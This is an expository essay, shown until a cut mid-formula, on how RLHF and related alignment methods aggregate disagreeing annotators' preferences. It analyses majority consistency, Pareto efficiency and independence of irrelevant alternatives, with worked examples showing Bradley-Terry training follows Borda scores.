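# Majority Consistency, Pareto Efficiency and Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in AI Alignment Methods

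## Choosing a model's response as a vote: the setting and the three properties

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and in keeping with human values. In many alignment methods for language models, people compare the model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the answers those people prefer. But people often disagree about which answer is better, and their preferences are used to train a single model. Every such method therefore contains a rule, explicit or implicit, for settling disagreement.

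Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, can be used to examine these rules. Theorists usually write down properties that a good rule ought to have, called axioms, and then prove which rules have them. Majority consistency requires that a response most people rank first should win. Pareto efficiency requires that a response everyone prefers to another should rank above it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the choice between two responses should not depend on a third.

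### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person called an annotator picks the better one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains that some developers instead ask annotators to rank or score several responses at once, and that in "constitutional" variants an AI model compares the responses, guided by written principles.

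The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every response a score. The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores r(a) and r(b):

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the annotators' recorded choices as closely as possible.

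In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as the expected reward minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have moved. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β·r). If two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, it becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 148 times as likely with β = 5. A small mistake in how the reward model combines people's judgements can therefore cause a large difference in what the language model does.

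### Annotators as voters, responses as candidates

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) fixes one prompt and treats all possible responses to it, up to a maximum length, as the candidates in an election. The annotators are the voters, and their rankings together form the preference profile. Because a language model gives each response a probability, the trained model corresponds to a voting rule that returns a lottery over candidates instead of one winner. Sorting the responses by the reward model's scores also produces a ranking, which is a more familiar kind of outcome. A researcher can apply the axioms to either the lottery or the ranking.

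An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates most of the definitions. Here, the example's 21 voters are annotators, and its four candidates are responses to one prompt.

| Annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

### Majorities and unanimity

Let n be the number of annotators and N(a, b) the number who rank a above b.

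A *majority winner* is a response that more than n/2 annotators rank first. The table has none, because A has the most first places with 8, and a majority requires 11. A rule has *majority consistency* if it ranks the majority winner first whenever there is one. For instance, if 13 of the 21 annotators ranked C first, the rule would have to rank C first.

The majority must be strictly more than half of the annotators. Maura-Rivero and colleagues write "at least half" in their formal definition, but no rule that returns a single winner can satisfy this when the annotators split evenly. If two of four annotators rank red first and the other two rank blue first, both colours qualify, and the rule would have to return both.

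A *Condorcet winner* is a response a with N(a, b) > N(b, a) for every other response b. In the table, C is the Condorcet winner because it beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. A rule has *Condorcet consistency* if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from the winner to the whole ranking. Suppose there is a ranking that, for every pair of responses a and b, places a above b exactly when more than n/2 annotators do. A rule has *pairwise majority consistency* if it returns that ranking whenever it exists. The paper requires this only when the reward model can express the ranking. For the table, the ranking is C, B, D, A.

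Such a ranking may not exist, because majority preferences can form a cycle, called a *Condorcet cycle*, even though no annotator's own ranking contains one. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

*Pareto efficiency* requires the rule to place a above b whenever every annotator does, that is, when N(a, b) = n. All 21 annotators in the table rank B above D, so the rule must place B above D. The property is also called Pareto optimality or unanimity.

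Every Condorcet-consistent rule is also majority-consistent, because the annotators who rank a majority winner first also prefer it to each rival, which makes it a Condorcet winner. The converse is false, as plurality voting shows. It elects the response with the most first places, so it is majority-consistent, but in the table it elects A, which loses to each of the other three responses by 13 to 8.

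A rule can satisfy pairwise majority consistency and still rank a majority winner last. Suppose three annotators all rank W first, but their majority preferences among A, B and C form a cycle. W is a majority winner, but no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, so the property allows any ranking, including one with W last. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) states that a cycle must exist when there is no Condorcet winner, but that a cycle can also exist when there is one. To see why a cycle must exist in the first case, assume there are no ties. Every response then loses to some other response. If we step from each response to one that beats it, we must eventually return to a response we have already visited, because the list is finite.

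Pareto efficiency and majority consistency do not imply each other. A rule that copies one chosen annotator's ranking is Pareto efficient, because it follows every unanimous preference, but it overrides any majority that disagrees with that annotator. A rule that puts the majority winner first and lists the remaining responses alphabetically is majority-consistent, but it can order them against a unanimous preference. A ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair satisfies both properties because, as Ge and colleagues point out, a unanimous preference is also a majority preference.

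The *Borda score* of a response is how often annotators prefer it, averaged over annotators and over the responses it is compared with. In the table, B wins 44 of its 63 individual comparisons (21 annotators times three other responses), a score of 0.70. C scores 0.60, A 0.38 and D 0.32. B is therefore the Borda winner, although C beats B head to head. The choice between C and B goes back to an 18th-century argument between Condorcet and Borda, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as still unsettled. This choice matters for alignment because, under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores.

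### Three versions of independence

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most confusing of the properties, partly because authors use the name for different things.

Kenneth Arrow's version of independence keeps the list of responses fixed and varies the annotators' opinions. If each annotator orders a and b the same way in two profiles, the collective order of a and b must also be the same in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example in which Borda scoring fails this condition. One voter ranks four candidates A-B-C-D and two rank them B-A-C-D. Borda scoring counts the individual comparisons each candidate wins, so B leads A by eight to seven. If the first voter then moves B from second place to last, B drops to six wins and A overtakes it, even though no voter has changed their order of A and B.

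In the menu version, the opinions stay fixed and the list of responses changes. Adding or removing a response should not reverse the order of two others. Borda count violates this with the same 21 annotators, all of whom ranked D below B. If D is removed, B loses 21 wins and falls to 23, while C loses only 14 and falls to 24, so the Borda winner changes from B to C.

Neither version implies the other. Suppose a developer computes Borda scores once, over the full list, and then picks the highest-scoring response among those still available. Removing a response no longer affects the others' scores, so this procedure passes the menu version, but it fails Arrow's for the same reason as before. A rule that copies one annotator's ranking when there are three responses and another annotator's when there are two passes Arrow's version on each list but fails the menu version. Arrow may have confused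 the two versions. He motivated his condition with a candidate who dies after the polling, which sounds like a change of menu, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example does not seem to illustrate his condition. Maura-Rivero and colleagues likewise define IIA in Arrow's way and then illustrate it by adding a third colour to a choice between two.

The third version, which R. Duncan Luce formulated in 1959, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and b to be the same in every menu that contains both. If a model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first must still be twice as likely as the second when the third is removed. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this because the odds of a against b are exp(r(a) − r(b)), whatever else is available. The optimal RLHF model also keeps its ratios when a response is removed, as long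 as the scores stay fixed. This protection is limited, because the scores come from comparisons among a particular set of responses. If the developer retrains the reward model on a different set, the scores can change and reverse the order of a and b.

Simple majority voting on each pair satisfies both Pareto efficiency and Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can satisfy both properties and always produce a ranking unless it lets a single voter's preferences decide the outcome.

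### How training differs from an election

An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and in the textbook case every voter ranks all of them. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how RLHF differs. The possible responses are practically unlimited, each annotator sees only a few of them, and the reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen. Halpern and colleagues add that the reward model has to generalise to new prompts and from the sampled annotators to a wider population of users.

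Dai and Fleisig conclude that the majority axiom has "no clear translation" to this setting because choosing a single winner is no longer the main aim, but this seems too strong. For one prompt and a fixed set of responses, one can ask whether the response with the highest reward is the majority's favourite. One can also ask, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues do, whether the trained model gives the majority's favourite nearly all of the probability. The axiom does not determine how to treat responses outside the set.

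Adapting a property can easily change it, as their own version of Condorcet consistency shows. They require a response to score higher when the population's average strength of preference favours it by some margin, but this average can disagree with the majority. If six annotators prefer a by one unit and four prefer b by three units, the average favours b even though most annotators prefer a.

Pairwise comparisons also don't show how many annotators rank a response first. Most alignment methods use only the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, pair by pair. Suppose one group of three annotators ranks the responses A-B-C, A-C-B and B-C-A, and another group ranks them A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B. In both groups, two of three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer A to C, and two prefer B to C. But a majority ranks A first in the first group, while only one annotator does in the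 second. A method that uses only pairwise shares gives the same result for both groups, so if it guarantees that A wins in the first, A must also win in the second.

### Errors and differences in values

Whether any of this matters depends on why annotators disagree. Suppose the prompt is an arithmetic problem and some annotators misread the working. The dissenting labels are then mistakes, and the task is to recover the correct answer despite them. Standard RLHF also treats disagreement as noise. Conitzer and colleagues note that it assumes people's choices reflect a single true reward function, apart from noise. Condorcet's jury theorem justifies majority voting in this case. It shows that if each voter is independently more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 101 annotators who are each right 60% of the time, the majority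 is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose the prompt asks whether assisted dying should be legal. Annotators may disagree because they hold different values, and there may be no hidden correct ranking for the reward model to estimate. Ge and colleagues argue for the axioms mainly in this second case, where an outcome has to be defended by how the rule treated people's preferences. Real feedback probably mixes both kinds of disagreement, often within a single comparison, and the label alone does not show which kind produced it. The axioms also do not correct for a bias that annotators share. Dai and Fleisig mention people's taste for long or flattering answers. If every annotator prefers the flattering response, a Pareto-efficient rule has to rank it higher.

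## Five annotators and three colours: how standard training passes over the majority's first choice

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a small example to show that RLHF lacks majority consistency. Five annotators judge whether a language model should name red, green or blue as its favourite colour.

| Annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | red, green, blue |
| 3 | blue, red, green |

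Three of the five annotators rank blue first, so blue is the majority winner, but red has the highest Borda score. Red wins seven individual comparisons (five against green and two against blue), blue wins six (three against each rival), and green wins two. Each colour takes part in ten comparisons, so the Borda scores are 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green. If a reward model orders the colours by Borda score, red gets the highest reward, and the language model learns to answer "red".

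### Why the reward model follows the Borda score

The link between Bradley-Terry training and Borda scores is a theorem, and its proof is short. Fix one prompt. Let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and write σ(t) for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that the model's predicted chance that a beats b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). Suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons, that every pair of responses comes up equally often, and that each response can take any score, whatever the others have. Training then looks for the scores that minimise

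L(r) = − Σ p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses.

Now raise the score of a slightly and see how the loss changes. Each rival b contributes σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b), which is the predicted share of wins for a over b minus the recorded share. At the minimum these contributions must add up to zero, so for every response a

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), summing over all b other than a.

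The right-hand side is the Borda score of a, up to a constant factor. Training therefore matches each response's total predicted wins to its total recorded wins, although it may get individual comparisons wrong.

To show that a higher total means a higher score, we add to both sides a comparison of a with itself, counted as a tie worth one half. The left-hand side becomes F(r(a)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all responses b, including a. F is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward, and vice versa.

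This proof follows Halpern and colleagues, who trace the matching condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The early authors assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results, which would make the Borda order the correct one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated the theorem for RLHF with annotators who disagree. In that setting the Borda order is one of several ways to settle the disagreement, and developers who use the standard loss adopt it whether or not they mean to.

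For the colours, set green's score at 0. The matching condition gives two equations:

σ(red) + σ(red − blue) = 1.4

σ(blue) + σ(blue − red) = 1.2

The solution is about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue. The resulting predictions differ from the annotators' choices on every pair.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first colour | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
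| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

All three errors are about 18 percentage points because the errors for each colour must cancel. The model underestimates support for red over green, so it must overestimate support for red over blue by the same amount. It therefore predicts that a majority prefers red to blue, when only 40% do.

No scores can fit all three rows. Blue beats red by 60 to 40 and beats green by 60 to 40, so a Bradley-Terry model that matched both results would give red and green equal scores. But all five annotators prefer red to green. Training compromises by raising red so far above green that red also passes blue.

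The gap of 0.31 between red and blue is small, and its effect depends on how strongly the developer optimises. If the three colours start out equally likely and β is 1, the optimal language model answers red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. If β is 10, it answers red 95% of the time.

The problem remains without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with enough data, DPO raises the probabilities of responses with higher Borda scores more. The theorem fixes only the order of these increases, so Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* goes too far when it says that DPO raises each probability in proportion to the Borda score. In the colour example with β at 1, red's Borda score is 3.5 times as high as green's, but its probability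 grows 4.7 times as much.

### What happens without green

Whether green is on the list determines whether red or blue wins, even though all five annotators prefer red to green. If the developer removes green, blue wins because three annotators prefer it to red and two prefer red. The fitted reward for blue is then 0.41 higher than the reward for red. Adding green back puts red ahead by 0.31, although no annotator has changed their mind. This violates the menu version of IIA.

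Arrow's version of independence fails too. If all three colours stay but the two annotators who like red best move green from second place to last, blue overtakes red, with eight comparisons won to red's seven. Those two annotators still prefer red to blue, and the other three still prefer blue to red.

Green affects the result because the points depend on how many places separate red and blue in each ranking. An annotator who ranks red first and blue third adds two points to red's lead over blue, while one who ranks blue first and red second subtracts one. With two annotators of the first kind and three of the second, red finishes one point ahead. Without green, each annotator counts for one point, so blue wins by one.

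### The experiments with Gemma

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether its result holds in real training. They used the pretrained version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Their prompt asked for a favourite colour and stopped just before the colour's name, so the response was a single word.

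The annotators were simulated. For each comparison, a program picked two colours at random, picked an annotator from the population in the table, and recorded which colour that annotator ranked higher. The training set contained 2,048 of these comparisons.

One copy of Gemma became the reward model, and a second learned from its scores through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A third copy learned through Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which needs no reward model. Under SPO, the model generates a batch of responses, and the reward for each is the average share of annotators who prefer it to the others in the batch. SPO approximates the maximal lottery, a voting rule that gives all of the probability to a majority winner.

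| Colours available | RLHF with PPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | Red, with probability close to 1 | Blue, with probability close to 1 |
| Red, blue | Blue, with probability close to 1 | Blue, with probability close to 1 |

SPO ends at blue because its rewards change with the mix of colours the language model produces. While the three colours are equally common, red gets a higher reward than blue (0.63 against 0.57) because it does so well against green. But green gets the lowest reward, so it becomes rarer. Once it has nearly disappeared, most of blue's opponents are red, and blue wins 60% of those comparisons. PPO's reward model does not adjust in this way, so its scores still reflect comparisons with green long after the language model has stopped producing it.

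The two training runs differed in more than the voting rule. SPO ran for 30 epochs and PPO for 4, with different batch sizes and learning rates. The researchers also filled a tenth of each SPO batch with colours drawn evenly at random, so that the model kept trying all of them. PPO's settings are still an unlikely explanation for the red answer, because PPO found the majority winner once green was removed. Chance is also unlikely, because each pair of colours appeared nearly 700 times, so the recorded share for red against blue should be within a few percentage points of 40%.

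The experiment therefore shows that the reversal still happens with noisy data, a neural reward model and an imperfect optimiser. It gives little evidence of how often such a reversal happens in practice, because the researchers chose a population for which Borda and the majority disagree. They also set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, so a word with a slightly higher reward can take nearly all of the probability. The SPO run used the exact share of annotators who preferred one colour to another. Those shares are easy to look up for three possible words, but for open-ended answers a developer would have to estimate them for pairs of texts that no annotator has compared.

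Real data show that pooling conflicting judgements changes what a reward model prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which half of the labels record which response is more helpful and the other half which is less harmful. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer for 4% of the prompts, the one trained only on the helpfulness labels for 52%, and the one trained on both for 25%. But this experiment cannot distinguish Borda from other ways of combining the labels, and it involved no majority winner.

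### The case for the majority's first choice

Does it matter that the model answers red? With only two responses there is a strong argument that it does. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for choosing between two options that meets a short list of conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as follows:

- Anonymity: if two annotators swap their votes, the result stays the same.
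- Neutrality: if every annotator swaps the two responses, the result swaps too.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one response, the other does not win.
- Positive responsiveness: if a response is winning or tied and gains support, it becomes the only winner.

Suppose two of five annotators prefer blue, two prefer red and one abstains. Anonymity and neutrality force a tie, since nothing distinguishes the two sides. If the fifth annotator now backs blue, positive responsiveness makes blue the winner. Any rule that chose red would have to treat the annotators unequally, favour red from the start, or ignore the extra vote.

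May's theorem does not extend directly to three responses. Borda is a counterexample, since it is anonymous and neutral and responds to added support. On two responses it agrees with majority rule. It gives every annotator the same number of points to hand out, so no annotator has more votes than another. Someone who objects to red in the colour example therefore has to object that, in the choice between red and blue, an annotator who happens to place green in between counts twice.

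The economists Dasgupta and Maskin offer one extension beyond two options. They add IIA to the list of conditions, and also require that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences and that the rule always reaches a decision. No rule satisfies every condition if the annotators can hold any ranking. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that when the possible rankings are restricted enough for some rule to satisfy every condition, majority rule is the only one that does.

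Another argument for choosing the majority winner is that fewer people can complain about it. If the model answers red, three of the five annotators can complain, and all three want blue instead, whereas if it answers blue, only two can complain. Whenever there is a majority winner, the same group of more than half the annotators prefers it to anything else the developer could pick. A Condorcet winner that is not also a majority winner has weaker support, because the majority that prefers it may be a different group of annotators for each alternative.

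The argument applies only when a majority winner exists. A prompt such as "Summarize the French Revolution" has an enormous number of possible answers, so more than half of the annotators are unlikely to share a favourite. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for Condorcet winners and suggest using the Smith set instead, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group by a majority. This set always exists, and choosing only from it respects majorities in a looser sense. Majority consistency is a different requirement and has no consequences for a prompt on which no response has majority support. It therefore matters most where the real choice is among a few positions, such as whether to answer a question or refuse.

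### The case for Borda

*The Sign Estimator* (2025), which proposes a different way to train on the preferences of a varied population, describes Borda count as unintuitive and lacking strong axiomatic justification. The second criticism is unfair, because H. Peyton Young gave axioms in 1974 that single out Borda count among the rules that award points by position. All of these rules also satisfy reinforcement, which means that if two separate groups of annotators each choose the same response, the combined group chooses it too. That would be useful to a developer who collects feedback country by country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that every Condorcet-consistent rule violates reinforcement, but majority consistency is compatible with it, since plurality voting has both properties.

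According to the encyclopedia, the mathematician Donald Saari makes the most persuasive case against always electing the Condorcet winner. He argues that annotators whose rankings form a perfect cycle should cancel out. In an example from Condorcet with 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40, but B has the higher Borda score, 109 to 101. Removing 33 voters whose rankings form balanced cycles leaves 48, of whom 28 prefer B to A, so on Saari's view B should have won.

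This argument does not support choosing red, though. None of the five annotators belongs to a cycle, because nobody ranks the colours green, blue, red. With three responses, cancelling cycles can never take away a response's majority. Each cycle contains three annotators, and only one of them ranks the majority winner first, so removing the cycle raises the winner's share of first places, which was already more than half.

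A better defence of red is that it is a compromise. Every annotator ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Red's average position is 1.6 and blue's is 1.8. Halpern and colleagues write that Borda favours broad acceptability over depth of support and moves polarising responses down the ranking. If a model has to give one answer to millions of people, a developer might reasonably choose one that few of them find terrible, even if a narrow majority would have preferred another.

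An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. They placed alternatives along a line from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everybody valued an alternative at its position on the line. From 0.8 upwards, half of the judgements were twice the alternative's position and the other half were zero. The Borda score rises to almost 0.9 just below 0.8, then drops to 0.45 at 0.8, where the alternatives become divisive. Their trained model learned scores that closely followed this pattern.

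The same tendency underlies the classic complaint, reported by Halpern and colleagues, that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could be one reason some language models feel like "the safe average". That is plausible, but deliberate safety training could also make a model bland, and the theorem cannot show how much each contributes.

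Borda does not always find the compromise either. Suppose 100 annotators rank a left-wing, a neutral and a right-wing answer to a political question. If 51 rank them left, neutral, right and 49 rank them right, neutral, left, the neutral answer is everybody's second choice. It wins 100 comparisons, but the left-wing answer wins 102, so Borda selects the answer that 49 people like least. Now add a fourth, badly written answer. The 51 rank it last, but the 49 rank it just above the left-wing answer, which they dislike even more. The neutral answer now wins narrowly, with 200 comparisons to 198 for the right-wing answer, and the left-wing answer drops to third with 153. The neutral answer won only because the set included a poor answer that the minority ranked above the majority's favourite, which is the role green plays in the colour example.

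### The verdict depends on the sample

Anyone who defends red as the better compromise must therefore explain why green was among the responses, and how often. So far every colour has appeared equally often. In practice, developers usually draw the responses from a language model, which produces some answers far more frequently than others. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the Borda score for this case. If μ(b) is the probability of drawing b, the score of a is

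½ · μ(a) + Σ μ(b) · p(a, b), summing over all b other than a.

For the five annotators, the formula makes red's score minus blue's equal to 0.5 · μ(green) − 0.1. Red scores higher than blue if green makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses, and lower if green makes up less. In the Gemma experiment, green made up a third, so the reward model scores red higher. If the model that generated the responses had generated "green" only one time in ten, the same annotators' preferences would have produced a reward model that scores blue higher.

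One possible defence of Borda is that, when the responses come from the starting model, the score measures how often annotators would prefer a response to what the model would otherwise have said, which is a sensible thing to improve. But the sample may not match the model's ordinary output. Stanford's chapter warns that annotation pipelines may oversample some kinds of response, such as longer or more controversial ones, and that this changes the implicit voting rule. A developer could change the sampling for cost or convenience without realising that it affects which side of a disagreement wins. Blue remains the majority winner however often green appears, since three of the five annotators rank it first.

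Annotators can also exploit this dependence. If the two who prefer red really rank blue second and green last, honest answers make blue win by eight comparisons to seven. If they claim to prefer green to blue, they produce the original table, and red wins by seven to six. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators in RLHF have this kind of incentive to misreport. Saari found Borda the least vulnerable of the position-based scoring rules to manipulation by small groups, but under a majority-consistent rule these two annotators could not have changed the result.

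## Near-duplicate responses: the dog, cat and feline example

Sampled responses often give the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model usually puts most of its probability on a few answers, and it can paraphrase, reorder or pad out each one in many ways. A set of sampled responses may therefore contain a dozen versions of one answer and only one of another.

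*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) shows how such duplicates can mislead a reward model. In its example, a language model guesses a person's favourite pet and can answer "dog", "cat" or "feline". Suppose half of the annotators prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If they choose between "dog" and "cat", each response gets half of the votes. If the developer adds "feline", the dog lovers still choose "dog", but the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline" because they have no reason to prefer either word.

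| Response | Choices from "dog" and "cat" | Choices from all three | Prediction for all three under Luce's IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| cat | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| feline | not offered | 25% | 33% |

"Feline" takes votes from "cat" and none from "dog", so the ratio between "dog" and "cat" changes from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates Luce's version of IIA.

The models used in RLHF still have Luce's property. When annotators choose from more than two responses, the standard loss uses an extension of Bradley-Terry called the logit model. It sets the probability of choosing response a to exp(r(a)) divided by the sum of exp(r(b)) over every listed response b. This formula describes a population in which everyone starts from the same scores and each person adds their own independent random bonus to each response. That is unrealistic for synonyms, since anyone who gives "cat" a large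 bonus will give "feline" one too.

In the colour example, IIA was a requirement on the collective choice, but here it is a false assumption about how people choose. We can reject this assumption and still require IIA of the collective choice. Adding "feline" doesn't change any annotator's preference between dogs and cats, so a good rule could ignore the synonym, but a reward model that relies on the false assumption may be affected by it.

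Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer cats and 40% prefer dogs. From the full list, 30% choose "cat", 30% choose "feline" and 40% choose "dog". A logit model can match these shares exactly by scoring "dog" ln(4/3), or about 0.29, above each of the other two. The language model then learns to answer "dog", although most annotators prefer cats. If the annotators had compared only "cat" with "dog", training would have correctly scored "cat" higher, by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

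### When the effect appears

Xu and colleagues simulated this situation with two kinds of message. Of the simulated annotators, 60% preferred the first kind and 40% the second, and none cared which message of their preferred kind they got. The starting model produced the first kind 80% of the time. When annotators chose between two messages at a time, both RLHF and DPO trained the model to produce the majority's kind almost always, given enough data. When annotators chose from longer lists, both methods trained it to produce the minority's kind.

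The paper also proves when this happens. Let ζ be the probability that the starting model produces the majority's kind, and let k be the number of responses on each list. With unlimited data, the language model ends up producing only the minority's kind if the majority's share of the annotators is below

F = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ).

F is the average share of places that the majority's kind occupies in lists that contain both kinds. The reward model therefore favours the minority's kind when the majority's kind receives a share of the choices smaller than F. For pairs, F is always one half, so any majority is enough for the reward model to favour the majority's kind. For three responses, F is (1 + ζ)/3. With ζ at 0.8, as in the simulation, the thresholds are as follows.

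| Responses per list | Share of annotators that the majority's kind needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 78% |

A 60% majority is exactly at the threshold with three responses and below it with four. As the lists grow, the threshold approaches ζ but never reaches it. The failure therefore occurs only if the starting model produces the majority's kind of response at a higher rate than the majority's share of the population. Such a model fills the lists with versions of the popular answer, which then split the vote.

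The same thing happened with real text. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, and told it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. They then used 800 of these choices to train a reward model built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model. When the annotators chose between one answer from each model, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher. When they chose from one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, although the annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

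The arithmetic explains the reversal. GPT-4's answers filled 75% of the places but won only 70% of the choices. If they had won 80%, they should have kept the higher scores. Under Luce's property, a concise answer that wins 30% of the choices against one informative answer should win only 12.5% against three. It still won about 30%, so training raised its score. (The paper illustrates this step with a share that rises from 2/5 to 2/3 under IIA, which is a mistake, since it would fall to 2/11.)

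Most RLHF data consist of pairs, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced there. Longer lists do occur, for example when a language model suggests several replies to a support agent, who sends one of them. Xu and colleagues suggest converting each such choice into several pairwise ones, but the obvious method, counting the chosen response as beating every other response on the list, does not help. Each dog lover then contributes two wins for "dog" over a cat answer, while each cat lover contributes only one win for a cat answer over "dog". With 60 cat lovers and 40 dog lovers, "dog" wins by 80 to 60, and its lead in score is the same ln(4/3) as before. Full rankings would solve the problem, because each cat lover would place both "cat" and "feline" above "dog", and the cat answers would win by 120 to 80.

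Some other training methods fail even on pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to produce a language model that gives each answer as often as people prefer it, and it uses the model's own probabilities as scores. Suppose there are ten ways to word an idea that 60% of annotators prefer, and 100 ways to word the alternative. To match the comparisons, each wording of the popular idea must be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The model then expresses the popular idea in only 15 of every 115 responses, or 13%. If each idea had ten wordings, the popular one would appear in the intended 60% of responses. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, which trains the language model to make the preferred response in each pair more probable than the other by some margin. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because there are far more ways to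 word a thousand-word answer than a ten-word one.

### How paraphrases change Borda scores

Pairwise training is safe in these examples only because there are two kinds of answer. With three kinds, duplicates can change the winner even if annotators never see more than two responses at once. In a simplified version of an example from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025), ten annotators judge descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food.

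| Annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | romance, art, food |
| 3 | food, romance, art |
| 3 | art, food, romance |

Now the developer adds a description focused on restaurants. Every annotator ranks it next to the food description, half of them just above and half just below.

| Description | Borda score without restaurants | Borda score with restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.55 | 0.50 |
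| Art | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Food | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Restaurants | not included | 0.47 |

Art beats each food description by seven to three, while romance loses to each by six to four. Adding a second food description therefore helps art and hurts romance, and art takes first place. The majority preferences in this example form a cycle, but duplicates can also affect the result without a cycle. In the colour example, where blue is a Condorcet winner, extra copies of green would still help red.

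Nicolaus Tideman described this problem for elections in 1987. He called a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. His property, *independence of clones*, requires that removing one clone not change whether the winner comes from the set, or whether any given candidate outside it wins.

Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to reward models. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but generated responses are more likely to be paraphrases. The scores of all the responses also matter, because the language model learns from them. The adapted property, *robustness to approximate clones*, therefore concerns nearby responses and the whole set of scores. It requires that for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0 there is a distance ε > 0 such that, when the developer adds a response within ε of an existing one,

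- the scores of these two responses differ by at most δ, and
- the score of every earlier response changes by at most δ.

The definition assumes that the recorded comparisons match the population's preferences. Otherwise, new comparisons might rightly change the scores by correcting errors in the data. Standard Bradley-Terry training does not satisfy the definition. The proof uses a version of the Paris example in which annotators sometimes make mistakes.

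### The weighted Bradley-Terry loss

To repair this, Procaccia and colleagues give near-duplicates less weight. They first use an embedding, which represents each text as a point in a space where similar texts should lie close together. The weight w(a) is the share of the response space that lies closer to a than to any other sampled response. Training then minimises

L(r) = − Σ w(a) · w(b) · p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(a) · r(a)²,

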